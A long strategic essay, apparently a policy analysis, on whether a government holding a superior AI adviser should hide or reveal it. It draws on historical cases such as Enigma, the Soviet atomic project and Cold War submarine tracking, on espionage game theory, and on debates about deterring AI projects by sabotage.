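A rival can damage a source without identifying it. In February 1942, the Atlantic U-boats adopted an Enigma with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley lost access to the U-boat cipher for ten months. The Germans still believed the cipher was sound when they made the change.

Historians and official studies give different motives for the change. Rohwer stressed the growth in radio traffic in explaining the separate U-boat cipher that came with the new machine. The US Navy study describes the fourth wheel only as "an attempt at greater security". Meyer lists it among the precautions of a navy worried about captured or betrayed keys. These accounts are compatible, because heavier traffic gives an enemy more material to work on, and a careful navy might strengthen its machine for that reason alone. None of them shows that Germany had deduced the break from Allied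 successes, so the damage probably came from a general precaution.

Later precautions were more clearly linked to suspicion. In late 1942 the German air force's chief signals officer called Enigma only "50 percent secure" and banned the sending of operational orders by radio. In March 1944 the Allies sank a tanker and a submarine at a meeting in the Indian Ocean without first arranging a sighting to explain the attack. Meyer writes that this caused a crisis over the ciphers and led the navy to introduce separate settings for each U-boat. By February 1945 those settings protected nearly all the U-boat command's operational messages, and the British solved only three of them, for brief periods. The remedy worked, but that same month Dönitz still gave Hitler the wrong explanation, that the Allies were finding his submarines through radar and betrayal.

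Meyer uses this history to criticise the doctrine that a codebreaking success will end if the enemy learns anything about it. The Germans learned a good deal about the attack on Enigma, yet the Allies kept reading it. He is equally doubtful that the source survived because the security rules were good. In his view it hung by "a very slender thread", and a few more interrogations might have ended it.

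### The CIA's missing agents

The CIA was similarly slow to identify Aldrich Ames, even though it had good reason to suspect a spy. Ames, a CIA officer who worked on Soviet counterintelligence, began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985 and soon betrayed many of the agency's most valuable Soviet agents. The KGB acted on his information conspicuously, arresting the agents in quick succession in 1985 and 1986, and the CIA realised that something was badly wrong.

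Finding the cause took much longer. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer who fled to the Soviet Union in 1985, had betrayed some operations, which could explain part of the damage. Like radar in the Atlantic, Howard was a real cause that made it easier to overlook a second one. Investigators also considered whether the KGB had broken into the agency's communications or its Moscow embassy. The arrests in Moscow had alerted the agency to a problem, but investigators identified Ames by linking his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

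Before it knew what had gone wrong, the CIA restricted knowledge of its new Soviet cases to a much smaller group of officers, which would have reduced what any traitor could sell. A rival that can't explain its defeats might likewise start keeping its plans off networks, and an advisory AI would then have less information to use, even if nobody had guessed that it existed.

### When the rival already suspects AI

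A serious objection to applying the German case to AI is that governments today expect other governments to use AI, whereas German investigators thought continuous reading of Enigma was close to impossible and so preferred even clumsy alternative explanations. A government today would not need an informant in Washington to suggest the possibility, and the same run of successes would take it further towards the right answer than it took Maertens. How much further depends on how likely each thought that answer was beforehand.

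The objection is strong, but the Germans were not as ignorant as it implies. They knew the Allies had codebreakers. They accepted that the Allies had captured machines and might read messages for a while with stolen keys. They rejected the stronger claim that the Allies were reading the cipher month after month without stealing each new key. Because the weaker claim was familiar and partly true, they used it to explain evidence for the stronger one.

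Something similar could happen with an advisory AI, although this is conjecture. A rival might believe that the holder's ministers consult AI models, as its own do, and never suspect that one of those models is far better than anything it has. The rival would then credit the holder's success to ordinary AI and capable diplomats. The belief that everyone uses AI may even make the exceptional system harder to spot.

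People also blame familiar causes that are not responsible. The German army suspected that its own cipher clerks were choosing settings by arrangement with the Allies. U-boat crews reported unexplained underwater noises, and headquarters tried to work out whether the noises came from new Allied devices, a bluff or sea creatures. In August 1943, the month of the warning from Washington, the naval communications service set up a new section to study radar and other means of locating submarines. This work was worthwhile because radar was a real danger, but it did not address the cipher's weakness.

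If a rival comes to suspect AI by default, it may credit AI with successes that came from a shrewd foreign minister, a well-placed spy or a lucky guess. True and false alarms would then look much alike, so the rival could infer little from suspicion alone about who had a superior AI adviser. This gives a country with such an adviser some cover, but it also makes restraint less useful, because the rival may suspect the country however carefully it behaves. A rival that acts on a false alarm could also sabotage the data centres of a country that has no such adviser.

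## The case that rivals already know and are already racing

If governments suspect each other of using AI no matter how they behave, careful behaviour may protect very little. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher turned forecaster, made a related argument in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he expects the companies that build it to hide it for months, partly because they fear that competitors would race harder if they knew.

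Kokotajlo used to think that openness would be harmful for much the same reason. He now thinks the race is happening anyway and that rivals will be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless" of what anyone announces. He also expects the Chinese government to learn the main facts through spying and hacking, even if it never gets the AI itself. He cites the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, which was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. On this view, secrecy mostly keeps information from the public and the scientists who could check whether the AI is safe. He says he isn't confident in the argument.

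Kokotajlo was writing about how companies should develop AI, not whether governments should hide the advice they take from it, though he assumes that people with access will ask it about everything "from grand strategy to petty office politics". If his argument were applied to an advisory AI, the holder could follow its advice without much disguise. Rivals would learn from the holder's good decisions only what they already knew, and knowing it for certain wouldn't make them move any faster. The claims that rivals already know and that they wouldn't speed up need separate tests, because a rival could know about the AI and still be able to work harder.

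### What rivals can see without watching decisions

A government that wants to judge another country's AI can start with the models on sale. Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China, but Chinese researchers follow them closely. *Claude Mythos*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, collects their reactions to Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some discuss what the model means for Chinese labs' business and China's position in cybersecurity.

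Companies also announce results from models they have not released. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. In 2025 it reported gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a model that the public would not get for months, as Acharya and Delaney pointed out in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Such announcements help a company attract investors and staff. A government that wanted to hide its advisory AI would therefore need its supplier to give up some of this publicity.

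Government contracts provide public evidence too. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite US defence awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Journalists have described the AI tools that American forces used to choose targets in the war on Iran. Even without such evidence, a rival may assume that a company's AI is at its government's disposal. Patell and Guest quote research that found Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as a sign of American state power.

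Rivals may also learn about a new model through spies. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold calls security at Western AI labs "shockingly lax". The America First Policy Institute worries that thousands of employees, many of them foreign nationals, may know about a new model before the American government does.

How much these sources reveal depends partly on how far ahead unreleased models are. The America First Policy Institute puts their lead over public models at about two months in early 2026. It thinks the gap is probably widening, because companies now give some customers, such as cybersecurity teams, access before general release. Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. These estimates measure different things, because a company can announce a result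 long before it releases the model, as OpenAI did with o3, or say nothing until release day.

A foreign rival may be further behind than either estimate suggests. Fortune (2026) reported in June that V4, the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed about as well as American models released in February and March. Adding the two-month lead of unreleased models would put the best American systems roughly five or six months ahead of V4. This estimate is crude because DeepSeek presumably has unreleased models too, and nobody has measured the gap in strategic advice. Such a short lead would also be a reason to use the advantage early.

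Governments have noticed less than their list of sources would suggest. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. DeepSeek credited its success partly to better algorithms, which do not show up in satellite images. Arnold uses the case to argue that counting chips and data centres is a poor way to measure progress. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point likewise questions the common assumption that great powers can see how far their competitors' AI has advanced.

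Kokotajlo's claim may therefore hold better when the rival is China than when it is the United States. Arnold thinks China can currently learn about its rival's AI more easily, because American labs are less secure and Chinese companies work closely with a government that can watch its own citizens more freely. Many Chinese companies publish their models, which helps Washington somewhat. But if China had the AI giving superior advice, the United States might have little idea what Chinese leaders were consulting.

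### Whether leaders use it, and whether it works

Most of this evidence shows that a capable model exists, but it shows much less about whether a president or foreign minister follows the model's advice.

The 2026 reporting on Mythos is an example. Relaying a Bloomberg story, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* (August 2026) described Chinese officials who feared that the model could become an offensive cyber weapon. It also reported that the American government had banned its agencies from using Anthropic's tools and that the company was fighting the ban in court. A Chinese official who believed this would have known that America had a formidable model and would have had some reason to doubt that American leaders were consulting it. American officials can be uninformed too, and the America First Policy Institute complains that a company could develop dangerous new capabilities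 without the government knowing.

Rivals would find it even harder to learn whether the advice is any good. Outsiders can test an AI's hacking ability because an attack on software either works or fails. The Next Web cites an assessment in which Mythos wrote working attack code on the first attempt more than 83% of the time. Nobody has a comparable score for advice on when to sign a treaty. A rival could ask the same public model the same questions, but it would not have the holder's secret files and would still have to wait years to learn which answers were right.

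Suppose a rival is 95% sure the holder has a far more capable model. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the holder's leaders rely on the model if it exists, and a 30% chance that the resulting advice is much better than its own staff's. Multiplying these gives about a 14% chance that the rival faces a superior adviser. The rival already knows about the AI in the ordinary sense, but still thinks it probably faces no such adviser. A series of unusually good decisions by the holder could change its mind.

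The claim that rivals already know is mostly right about the models but weak when applied to their advice. Unless a rival has a spy in the leader's office, the holder's conduct may be its best evidence that the advice works.

### The Soviet bomb before and after Hiroshima

The atomic precedent Kokotajlo cites is good evidence that a determined rival will find out, but much weaker evidence that finding out for certain makes no difference.

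Soviet spies were reporting on British and American work on the atomic bomb from 1941. In 1943 the Soviet government set up a laboratory in Moscow under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who used the stolen papers to decide which methods to pursue. By the summer of 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium weapon.

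For most of the war, though, the Soviet project stayed small. Kurchatov had only a few dozen scientists in 1944. That September he complained to Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, that the work was unsatisfactory and the uranium supply especially poor. Beria reportedly suspected that the intelligence might be a trick to make the Soviet Union waste its resources. The leadership had the reports but did not yet treat the bomb as urgent.

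The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later the Soviet leadership put Beria in charge of a special committee that could draw on the whole economy, and created an agency to build the mines, factories and reactors. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a grand scale and not to look for cheaper ways. The first Soviet bomb, a close copy of the American one, exploded on 29 August 1949.

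Spies gave Soviet scientists a working design and steered them away from dead ends, which historians commonly think saved a year or two. But the spies could not supply uranium ore or persuade the leadership to assign a large workforce to the project. Kurchatov learned little physics from Hiroshima, but the bombing ended doubts about whether the weapon would work and got him the resources he had been asking for.

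The end of the war in Europe complicates this reading. It freed people and factories, so the project would probably have grown in 1945 or 1946 anyway. But Germany had surrendered in May, and the reorganisation came only after Hiroshima. Hiroshima showed both that the bomb worked and that the United States would use it, and no sequence of clever treaties would frighten a rival in the same way.

Kokotajlo's case is also stronger because China already has large AI companies competing hard with one another, whereas the Soviet Union of 1944 had put very little into the bomb and so had enormous room to speed up. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own specialised programming within a year. Liu wrote that slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on, leaving him "no choice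 but to join the cruel arms race". News that American diplomats had an excellent AI adviser would probably do little to make him work harder.

However, Liu builds models and does not decide whether his government uses them for strategy. A country could have a huge AI industry while its foreign ministry treated the technology as a tool for summarising cables. Its effort on advisory AI would then resemble the Soviet bomb project in 1944, when the knowledge was available but the leadership was unconvinced. This comparison is conjecture, since little public evidence shows how seriously any government takes AI advice on grand strategy. But it suggests that a rival's AI industry may be "racing as hard as they can" without its government making a similar effort to use AI for strategic advice.

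### How China reacted to Mythos

The closest recent test is China's reaction to Mythos. On 12 June 2026 the American government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and a restricted version called Fable 5. It eased the controls later that month. In July, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported that China was considering such a law and that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to their models. The talks reportedly came days after Mythos alarmed people responsible for cyber defence.

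By August, Chinese officials were preparing to sanction and possibly blacklist American AI companies if Washington moved first, according to The Next Web, but they had not acted. Anthropic does no business in China, so penalties against it would have been mainly symbolic.

This is some evidence that a demonstrated capability can prompt new planning in a country that was already racing. It is not evidence of faster spending, because neither report describes a bigger budget or more data centres. The proposed law may have been a response more to American restrictions than to the model. The Next Web's account also comes second-hand from unnamed people.

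The timing suggests that Beijing was holding back part of its response. Xi Jinping was due in the United States on 24 September, and Chinese officials wanted a friendly mood at AI talks beforehand. A government that delays its response for the sake of a summit can still do more, and proof that it was losing to a rival with a superior AI adviser might change how it weighed the summit against the race.

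An older case also rests on timing. In May 2017, AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, in China. That July, the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Officials must have been working on the plan before the match, so AlphaGo's victory can't have been the sole cause. It may have helped the plan's supporters, much as the bombing of Hiroshima helped Kurchatov.

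### What a convinced rival could do

A rival that became certain AI was behind the holder's success could spend more on AI in general, but it might gain more by using its existing models differently. It could have its leaders consult its best model, give the model secret information and train staff to question its advice. Its total spending on AI might barely change, because the computing would cost little compared with developing a new model. Persuading ministers to trust the model would be harder, but the holder's success would give them a strong reason to.

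Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a competitor's AI projects, which supports Kokotajlo's view that they already do. But a rival that believed the holder's leaders relied on an AI could redirect its spies to the advice itself. Reading it might reveal the holder's next moves, as Enigma decrypts revealed where U-boats were going. The rival might also fix whatever weakness the advice had exploited, as the Soviet navy did by making its submarines quieter after the Walker spy ring revealed how well the Americans could track them.

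Sabotage would be far more dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI leads its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert interference and go on to cyberattacks or, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack, but MAIM depends on striking first.

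Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states have the motive and the means. A country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every cognitive task, might be able to neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons. The data centres that develop such systems are too large and hot to bury easily, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja most want states to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help.

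Arnold objects that rivals would have to see what the other side was doing, and often couldn't. A government might mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence and attack when there was no threat. It might also miss a better algorithm and wait too long. Progress could come in quick bursts at several sites, and efforts to watch the work more closely could look like attempts to steal it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, adds that the basic threat is not credible given what either country could hit without nuclear weapons. Other RAND critics, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that the threat would deter, because a country that stopped its own programme would lose about as much as one whose programme a rival had destroyed, and so might as well continue.

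Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but say this is a problem with the race itself, whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. They also think a threat can be useful without stopping a programme, by pushing a country towards less alarming methods and forcing it to spend money on protection.

MAIM is an awkward fit for an advisory AI. Its supporters want to stop a system still in development, but a rival that noticed years of excellent decisions would be dealing with a finished one. The holder could keep copies in several places, and a system that serves only a few officials would probably need much less hardware than the project that created it. Sabotage could still delay the next version. A worried rival might also mistake diplomatic success for evidence of an intelligence recursion when the holder had only found a good use for an ordinary commercial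 model.

Arnold's objection also counts against the claim that rivals already know. If they can't judge each other's progress from chips and data centres, the holder's decisions become more valuable evidence. Whether that evidence makes an attack more likely depends on what the rival believed before. Patell and Guest note that a government may be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get it and whether it would use it to threaten other countries' survival. These doubts make reassurance easier, and a run of brilliant American successes could remove some of them. But a government that already feared the worst might strike early because it was uncertain, and better information might calm it.

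### Distrusting the holder's offers

A rival could also stop trusting the holder's offers, even fair ones. The holder could promise to use its advantage with restraint, but Patell and Guest explain why such promises may do little to reassure rivals. A government that keeps its word today might behave differently once AI has made it much stronger, because the penalties that restrain it now could become trivial compared with what it stood to gain. Its leaders could also be replaced, or become more ambitious as domination came within reach. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that states cannot trust any rival's assurances about superintelligence.

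A rival that refused every offer would miss some that benefit both sides. Game theory suggests that the rival may have a better option once it knows how well the holder can predict it. *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) studied games in which one player can pay for imperfect information about how the other plans to respond. Spying helps that player by revealing the opponent's plans. But the opponent also knows that someone is watching, as Xiaoming Wang explains in *Strategically Acting on Information* (2024). It can settle on a plan in advance and count on the spy to discover it, which gives it the advantage of moving first.

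One of their examples is the chain-store game. A chain threatens to start a price war if a competitor opens nearby. A price war would hurt the chain too, so the competitor doesn't believe the threat. It opens its shop, and the chain gives way. But if the competitor can pay to see the chain's plans, a chain that has really committed to a price war benefits from the spying, because the competitor sees the commitment and stays away.

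Solan and Yariv found that in games of this kind the competitor spies if and only if the usual outcome differs from the one the chain could get by committing first. An earlier version of the paper, *Games with Espionage* (1998), found that when spying is cheap enough, some chains plan to fight and others plan to give way. If every chain had the same plan, no competitor would pay to spy, and without spying a chain would gain nothing by preparing to fight.

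A standard model of competing producers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two firms with no costs each choose how much to produce, and the market price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now suppose firm B has a spy in firm A who reveals A's output before B chooses, and A knows about the spy. A can produce 6, knowing that B will see this and do best by producing only 3. The price falls to 3, so A earns 18 and B earns 9. B would have earned more if A had not known about the spy, or if B had no spy at all.

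The result depends on how the firms compete. In *To spy or not to (fire the) spy*, Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter (2016) analysed firms that sell similar products and compete by setting prices. If everyone knows about the spy, both firms' profits rise, and the firm that employs the spy gains more. The spied-on firm can set a high price, confident that its competitor will see it and raise its own. When firms compete over quantities, as in the numerical example, only the spied-on firm benefits.

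An advisory AI that predicted a rival well would act somewhat like the spy, though this is an inference. Suppose the rival decides to reject any treaty whose value its own staff cannot work out. Announcing this rule might not convince the AI's holder, since governments often bluff. But if the AI can tell that the rival means it, the holder will stop proposing complicated treaties and offer simple ones. The AI's skill would have made the rival's refusal more effective. A rival that did not know about the AI would have less reason to adopt the rule.

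This would not help in every contest. A U-boat commander gains nothing by committing to a position the enemy can see, because his safety depends on being hard to find. Firm rules are also a poor defence against an adviser that finds new moves, since a rival can't write a rule against a move it hasn't imagined. A government that rejects everything it can't fully evaluate will also turn down some good agreements.

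A rival that suddenly hides its plans could also reveal information by doing so. In the price-setting model, Fan and colleagues found that a firm never gains by dismissing a spy it has identified. A high-cost firm is happy for its competitor to know its costs, because the competitor will then raise its price too. Only a low-cost firm would want the spy gone, so dismissing the spy would reveal roughly what the spy would have reported. A rival that hid its plans only before important moves would give an observant adviser a similar clue.

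How much the holder loses may depend on whether the rival knows how accurate the predictions are. Wang summarises a 2014 model by Barrachina and colleagues in which a monopolist can expand its factory to discourage a competitor, while the competitor spies on it. When both sides know how accurate the spying is, the monopolist benefits, and benefits more as accuracy rises. When only the competitor knows, more accurate spying helps the competitor. By analogy, a holder whose rivals all knew it had an advisory AI would still have a reason to hide how good the AI was. Procurement records and public models reveal least about the AI's quality, which a long run of successful decisions could expose.

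## The case for showing the advantage on purpose

Hiding an advisory AI completely has a drawback too, because rivals won't adjust their behaviour to an advantage they don't know about. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks with nuclear weapons, but the machine can't deter anyone because the Soviets have kept it secret. The political scientists Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the film to introduce a real problem. Kubrick's machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it, but some real capabilities would not. A new tank is still useful after the enemy has read about it, whereas a technique for disabling missiles through a software flaw may be worthless once the enemy has repaired the flaw. Green and Long call such capabilities clandestine.

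Telling a rival about a clandestine capability without proof may achieve nothing, because the rival can dismiss the claim as a bluff, but offering proof may show the rival what to repair. Scholars had mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) argued instead that in a long peacetime competition the political gain can be worth the military risk.

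Austin Long explained why peacetime matters in a podcast by International Security (2021), the journal that published the article. In a war for survival, a state uses whatever it has. In a crisis, it might reveal a capability and frighten its rival into backing down, but the rival could then fix the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later. A state in a long peacetime competition has a better chance of a lasting gain, such as changing the kind of forces its rival builds.

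### When revealing makes sense

Green and Long's advice depends on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and how easily the rival could respond.

| | The rival can respond easily | The rival would struggle to respond |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no substitute | Hide it | Depends on how long the response would take |
| The state has substitutes | Depends on what a brief gain is worth | Reveal it |

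Their example of a capability worth hiding is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s that East German intelligence sources described. It was meant to disrupt Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear weapons. It could have been decisive in a war, but the Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily if they had known about it.

In 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published radio intercepts proving that Moscow was lying about the incident. The United States had other sources, and the Soviet air defence force resisted change and would have found new codes and procedures expensive. British ministers gained a similar political benefit when they read out Soviet telegrams in 1927, but they lost a source they could not replace, because Moscow could switch to one-time pads.

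The other two combinations are less clear. If a capability has no substitute but would take the rival years to counter, revealing it may be worthwhile, but if the rival counters it sooner than expected, the state loses something it cannot replace. If the capability is one of many and easy to counter, like one software flaw among dozens, the state loses little by revealing it but may not gain much.

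Long doesn't treat the two variables as a complete list. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, adds several considerations, including how much the rival cares about the capability, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, and how soon the state revealing the capability can move on to something better.

### American tracking of Soviet submarines

Green and Long's main case is the American effort to follow Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union began patrols with a type of submarine that NATO called the Yankee, which had to operate fairly close to the American coast because its missiles had a limited range. According to Polmar and Moore's *Cold War Strategic ASW* (anti-submarine warfare), satellites and listening posts detected preparations to leave port, microphones on the seabed tracked the submarine past Norway, and an American submarine then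 took up the trail. In 1978 the USS Batfish followed one Yankee for 44 days without a break. The Soviet crew made this easier by using active sonar frequently and coming up to periscope depth twice a day on a rigid schedule.

The US Navy kept these operations so secret that, until the late 1970s, even its top-secret documents did not mention them. According to Long, the secrecy made sense in the 1960s. The tracking gave Washington a warning of Soviet preparations for war that it could not easily get elsewhere, and American officials expected the Soviets to find a way to counter the tracking if they learned about it.

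The Soviets did learn about it, from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who led a spy ring. In Long's account, they responded by building missiles with a much longer range and keeping their submarines near home, where Soviet forces could protect them. The United States needed years to recover part of its ability to find them.

The dates make it doubtful that Walker caused all of this. He began spying in the late 1960s, and the first of the new submarines, the Delta I, went to sea in 1972 with missiles that could travel 4,210 nautical miles and reach almost all of the United States from Arctic waters. A new submarine and missile usually take longer than those few years to develop, so Soviet designers had probably started the work for other reasons. The Batfish's long pursuit also happened roughly a decade after Walker's first reports. Polmar and Moore write that the Soviets used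 his material to revise their naval war plans, which is more plausible in so short a time.

In the 1980s American officials began talking openly about hunting the Soviet submarines. John Lehman, the navy secretary, declared in 1985 that American submarines would attack them "in the first five minutes of the war". In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, the navy's senior officer, published a strategy that included sinking them. By then, Long says, Washington believed that the Soviets would have great trouble building quiet submarines even if they knew a lot about how the Americans tracked them. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American military and industrial strength that was too high to climb. Long thinks this was fairly effective.

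It may not have changed Soviet thinking. In *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (SSBNs are nuclear-powered submarines that carry ballistic missiles), Perse (1986) reviewed official American statements since 1970 and found that they had implied such attacks all along. According to a memo issued with the study, Watkins's article "almost certainly came as no surprise to the Soviets". Perse mainly examined American intentions, whereas Long's argument is about American capability, so both may be right. But if the Soviets already expected attacks on their submarines, they had less to learn from the announcements.

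Washington's belief that the Soviets could not catch up was also doubtful. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000) calls 1960 to 1980 the "happy time" of American submarine hunting and the 1980s a period of "acoustic parity", when Soviet submarines were no longer much easier to hear than American ones. If that is right, the United States advertised a lead it was losing. This may still have been sensible, since a state gives up little by revealing an advantage that is about to disappear.

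### The danger of copying

A rival that learns of a capability may copy it as well as defend against it, and so may countries that the owner never meant to impress. David Allison and Stephen Herzog wrote a letter about the risks of technological diffusion in response to Green and Long's article. The journal published the letter with Green and Long's reply as *Correspondence* (2020).

The risk is clearest in cyber warfare, where an attack can leave behind code for others to study and reuse. Buchanan argues in *How States Drive the Diffusion of Cyber Capabilities* that states that depend heavily on networks should try to avoid operations that might spread new capabilities to their enemies, including non-state groups. Submarine tracking spreads less easily, because a country that read Watkins's article would still have needed seabed microphones, friendly coastlines and skilled crews to copy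 it.

Green and Long's framework could treat copying as another response by a rival, but that would leave out copying by a third country, which might have different targets. A state could correctly judge that its main rival would respond slowly and still regret showing a third country what was possible.

### Showing what it does but not how it works

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, suggests that a state can reveal what a system can do while hiding the technical details. For example, a navy might let others learn that it can hit ships accurately from a certain distance without disclosing how the missile finds them.

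Green and Long proposed something similar in 2017, using stealth aircraft as their example. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that it had aircraft that were hard to detect by radar, while allegedly feeding them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA judged that the Soviets knew enough to anticipate the threat but found no evidence that they had a system to counter it. This is weak evidence that the deception worked, because stealth may have been hard to counter even with accurate information.

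Holmes also warns that observers can be impressed by the wrong things. Soviet warships, with their missiles and antennae on deck, looked more dangerous than American ships, which kept their missiles inside the hull but had far better technology.

Too much secrecy can also leave people unprepared to use a system. Participants in classified war games often have to assume that secret weapons will work without knowing what they do, and one American organiser called such weapons "magic pixie dust". This would be less of a problem with an advisory AI, because leaders could consult it privately every day.

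### Revealing a capability in a crisis

Long sees limited value in revealing a capability during a crisis. Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, are more optimistic. Their study, *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), uses a formal model of a confrontation between two states to identify three situations in which revealing a capability would be rational.

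A much stronger state can show a new weapon instead of moving its forces if the other side has underestimated it. If the two sides are about equal and one is gambling recklessly, the other can reveal a weapon to make it reconsider. A state whose forces have performed badly in another war can also show something new to restore its reputation. Jensen expects Russia to do this because of its performance in Ukraine.

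In the first situation, the rival has to notice the weapon and conclude that the military balance is worse for it than it thought. Jensen therefore recommends supporting the display with diplomacy and other messages. Confronting a reckless rival also requires good intelligence about its leaders, who may be gambling more because of domestic politics than because they misjudge the balance. Even then, revealing the weapon could escalate the crisis or give the rival time to prepare a defence.

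The study illustrates these situations mostly with imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea, so it is more informative about when revealing an advantage would make sense than about how often it has worked. It also doesn't resolve Long's worry that a rival will back down, fix the weakness and return.

### Where an advisory AI belongs in the table

Green and Long wrote about military capabilities, so extending their table to an advisory AI is an inference. The AI belongs in the row for capabilities with no substitute, because if rivals matched a government's best model, its weaker models and human staff would not restore the lead.

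The column is harder to choose. A rival could not block an AI adviser by changing a cipher, so the AI looks hard to counter, as American submarine tracking did to Washington in the 1980s.

But what counts as slow depends on how long the holder needs the advantage to last. If Cote's dates are right, Soviet engineers took more than ten years after Walker's first reports to make their submarines comparably quiet. By the rough estimate given earlier, the best Chinese models may be only five or six months behind the best American ones. A rival that close could have an equally good adviser before the holder had benefited from a single treaty. For a holder with such a short lead, the AI would be irreplaceable and fairly easy to answer, which is the combination that Green and Long would hide. With a lead of several years, the AI would belong in the less certain cell next to that one.

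The holder could more safely reveal that it has an AI with great skill at negotiation than reveal the AI's specific findings. Suppose the AI notices that a rival's negotiators always give ground in the last two days before a deadline. If they found out, they could correct the habit within a week, so the holder should protect this finding as it would protect knowledge of a software flaw. If the rival learned only that the holder has such an AI, it wouldn't know which habits to change. Holmes recommends something similar for weapons.

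Mahnken's point about moving on to something better also applies here, because a holder that expects to have a much stronger model within months has less to lose by showing the current one. It would still reveal to other countries that such advice is possible, which might be the most useful thing they could learn.

### What a convincing demonstration would look like

Mahnken lists parades, flyovers, arms shows and leaked news stories among the ways to reveal a weapon. Good advice is much harder to display, because its value depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Announcing that a government has a superior AI adviser would prove little, because a government without one would have the same reason to announce it. Mahnken suggests that the United States might sometimes hint at capabilities that don't exist.

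The holder could enter its AI in public contests, such as diplomatic games or war games against respected foreign strategists. AlphaGo's victories at Go impressed Chinese military writers. But a game has fixed rules and a quick result, while a government has to decide what it wants and may wait years to find out whether it chose well. A spectacular win could therefore impress rivals more than it should, as the missiles on Soviet decks did.

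Sealed forecasts would be closer to real politics. The holder could write down the AI's predictions and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but would not match if anyone altered a word. After the events, the holder would release the document so that anyone could check it against the code. To prevent cheating, the holder would have to commit to one set of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a holder that secretly sealed them all could later release only the one that was entirely correct. Even an honest success would show only that the AI was good at forecasting. An adviser also has to know what to do about the events it foresees, and following its advice may prevent them.

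The AI's owner could also let outsiders use it. Two countries with a border dispute could ask it for a settlement and compare its proposal with their own diplomats' work. If the rival's officials tried it on their own problems, they would get better evidence than any contest could give them. But they could also save its answers and use them to train a competing model to copy it.

The holder might instead prove its advantage privately, by telling the rival's ambassador what final offer the rival's leaders had secretly settled on and explaining how the AI had worked it out from public evidence. The leaders would know at once that the prediction was right, but they might blame a spy. If they believed the explanation, they would learn which habits had given them away.

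Most of these demonstrations would take months or years, so they would be of little use in the crises Jensen considers. The holder would need to establish the AI's reputation before a crisis.

### Whether it would deter rivals or provoke them

A threat deters best when the rival can avoid harm by behaving well, as a country can avoid nuclear retaliation by not attacking. Good behavior would not spare a rival from facing a superior AI adviser, because the country with the AI would presumably keep taking its advice whatever the rival did. A well-known advisory AI might discourage particular moves, such as a bluff that the rival expects the AI to detect. It would be weaker as a general deterrent, since the rival's obvious remedy would be to get an equally good AI.

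Uncertainty about a rival's abilities might deter a government even without proof of them. Jensen cites a 1987 proposal by RAND researchers on exploiting Soviet fears of American technological superiority. Those fears forced Soviet leaders to allow for unpleasant surprises. A government known for excellent AI might prompt some of the same caution in its rivals without ever showing them how good its adviser was.

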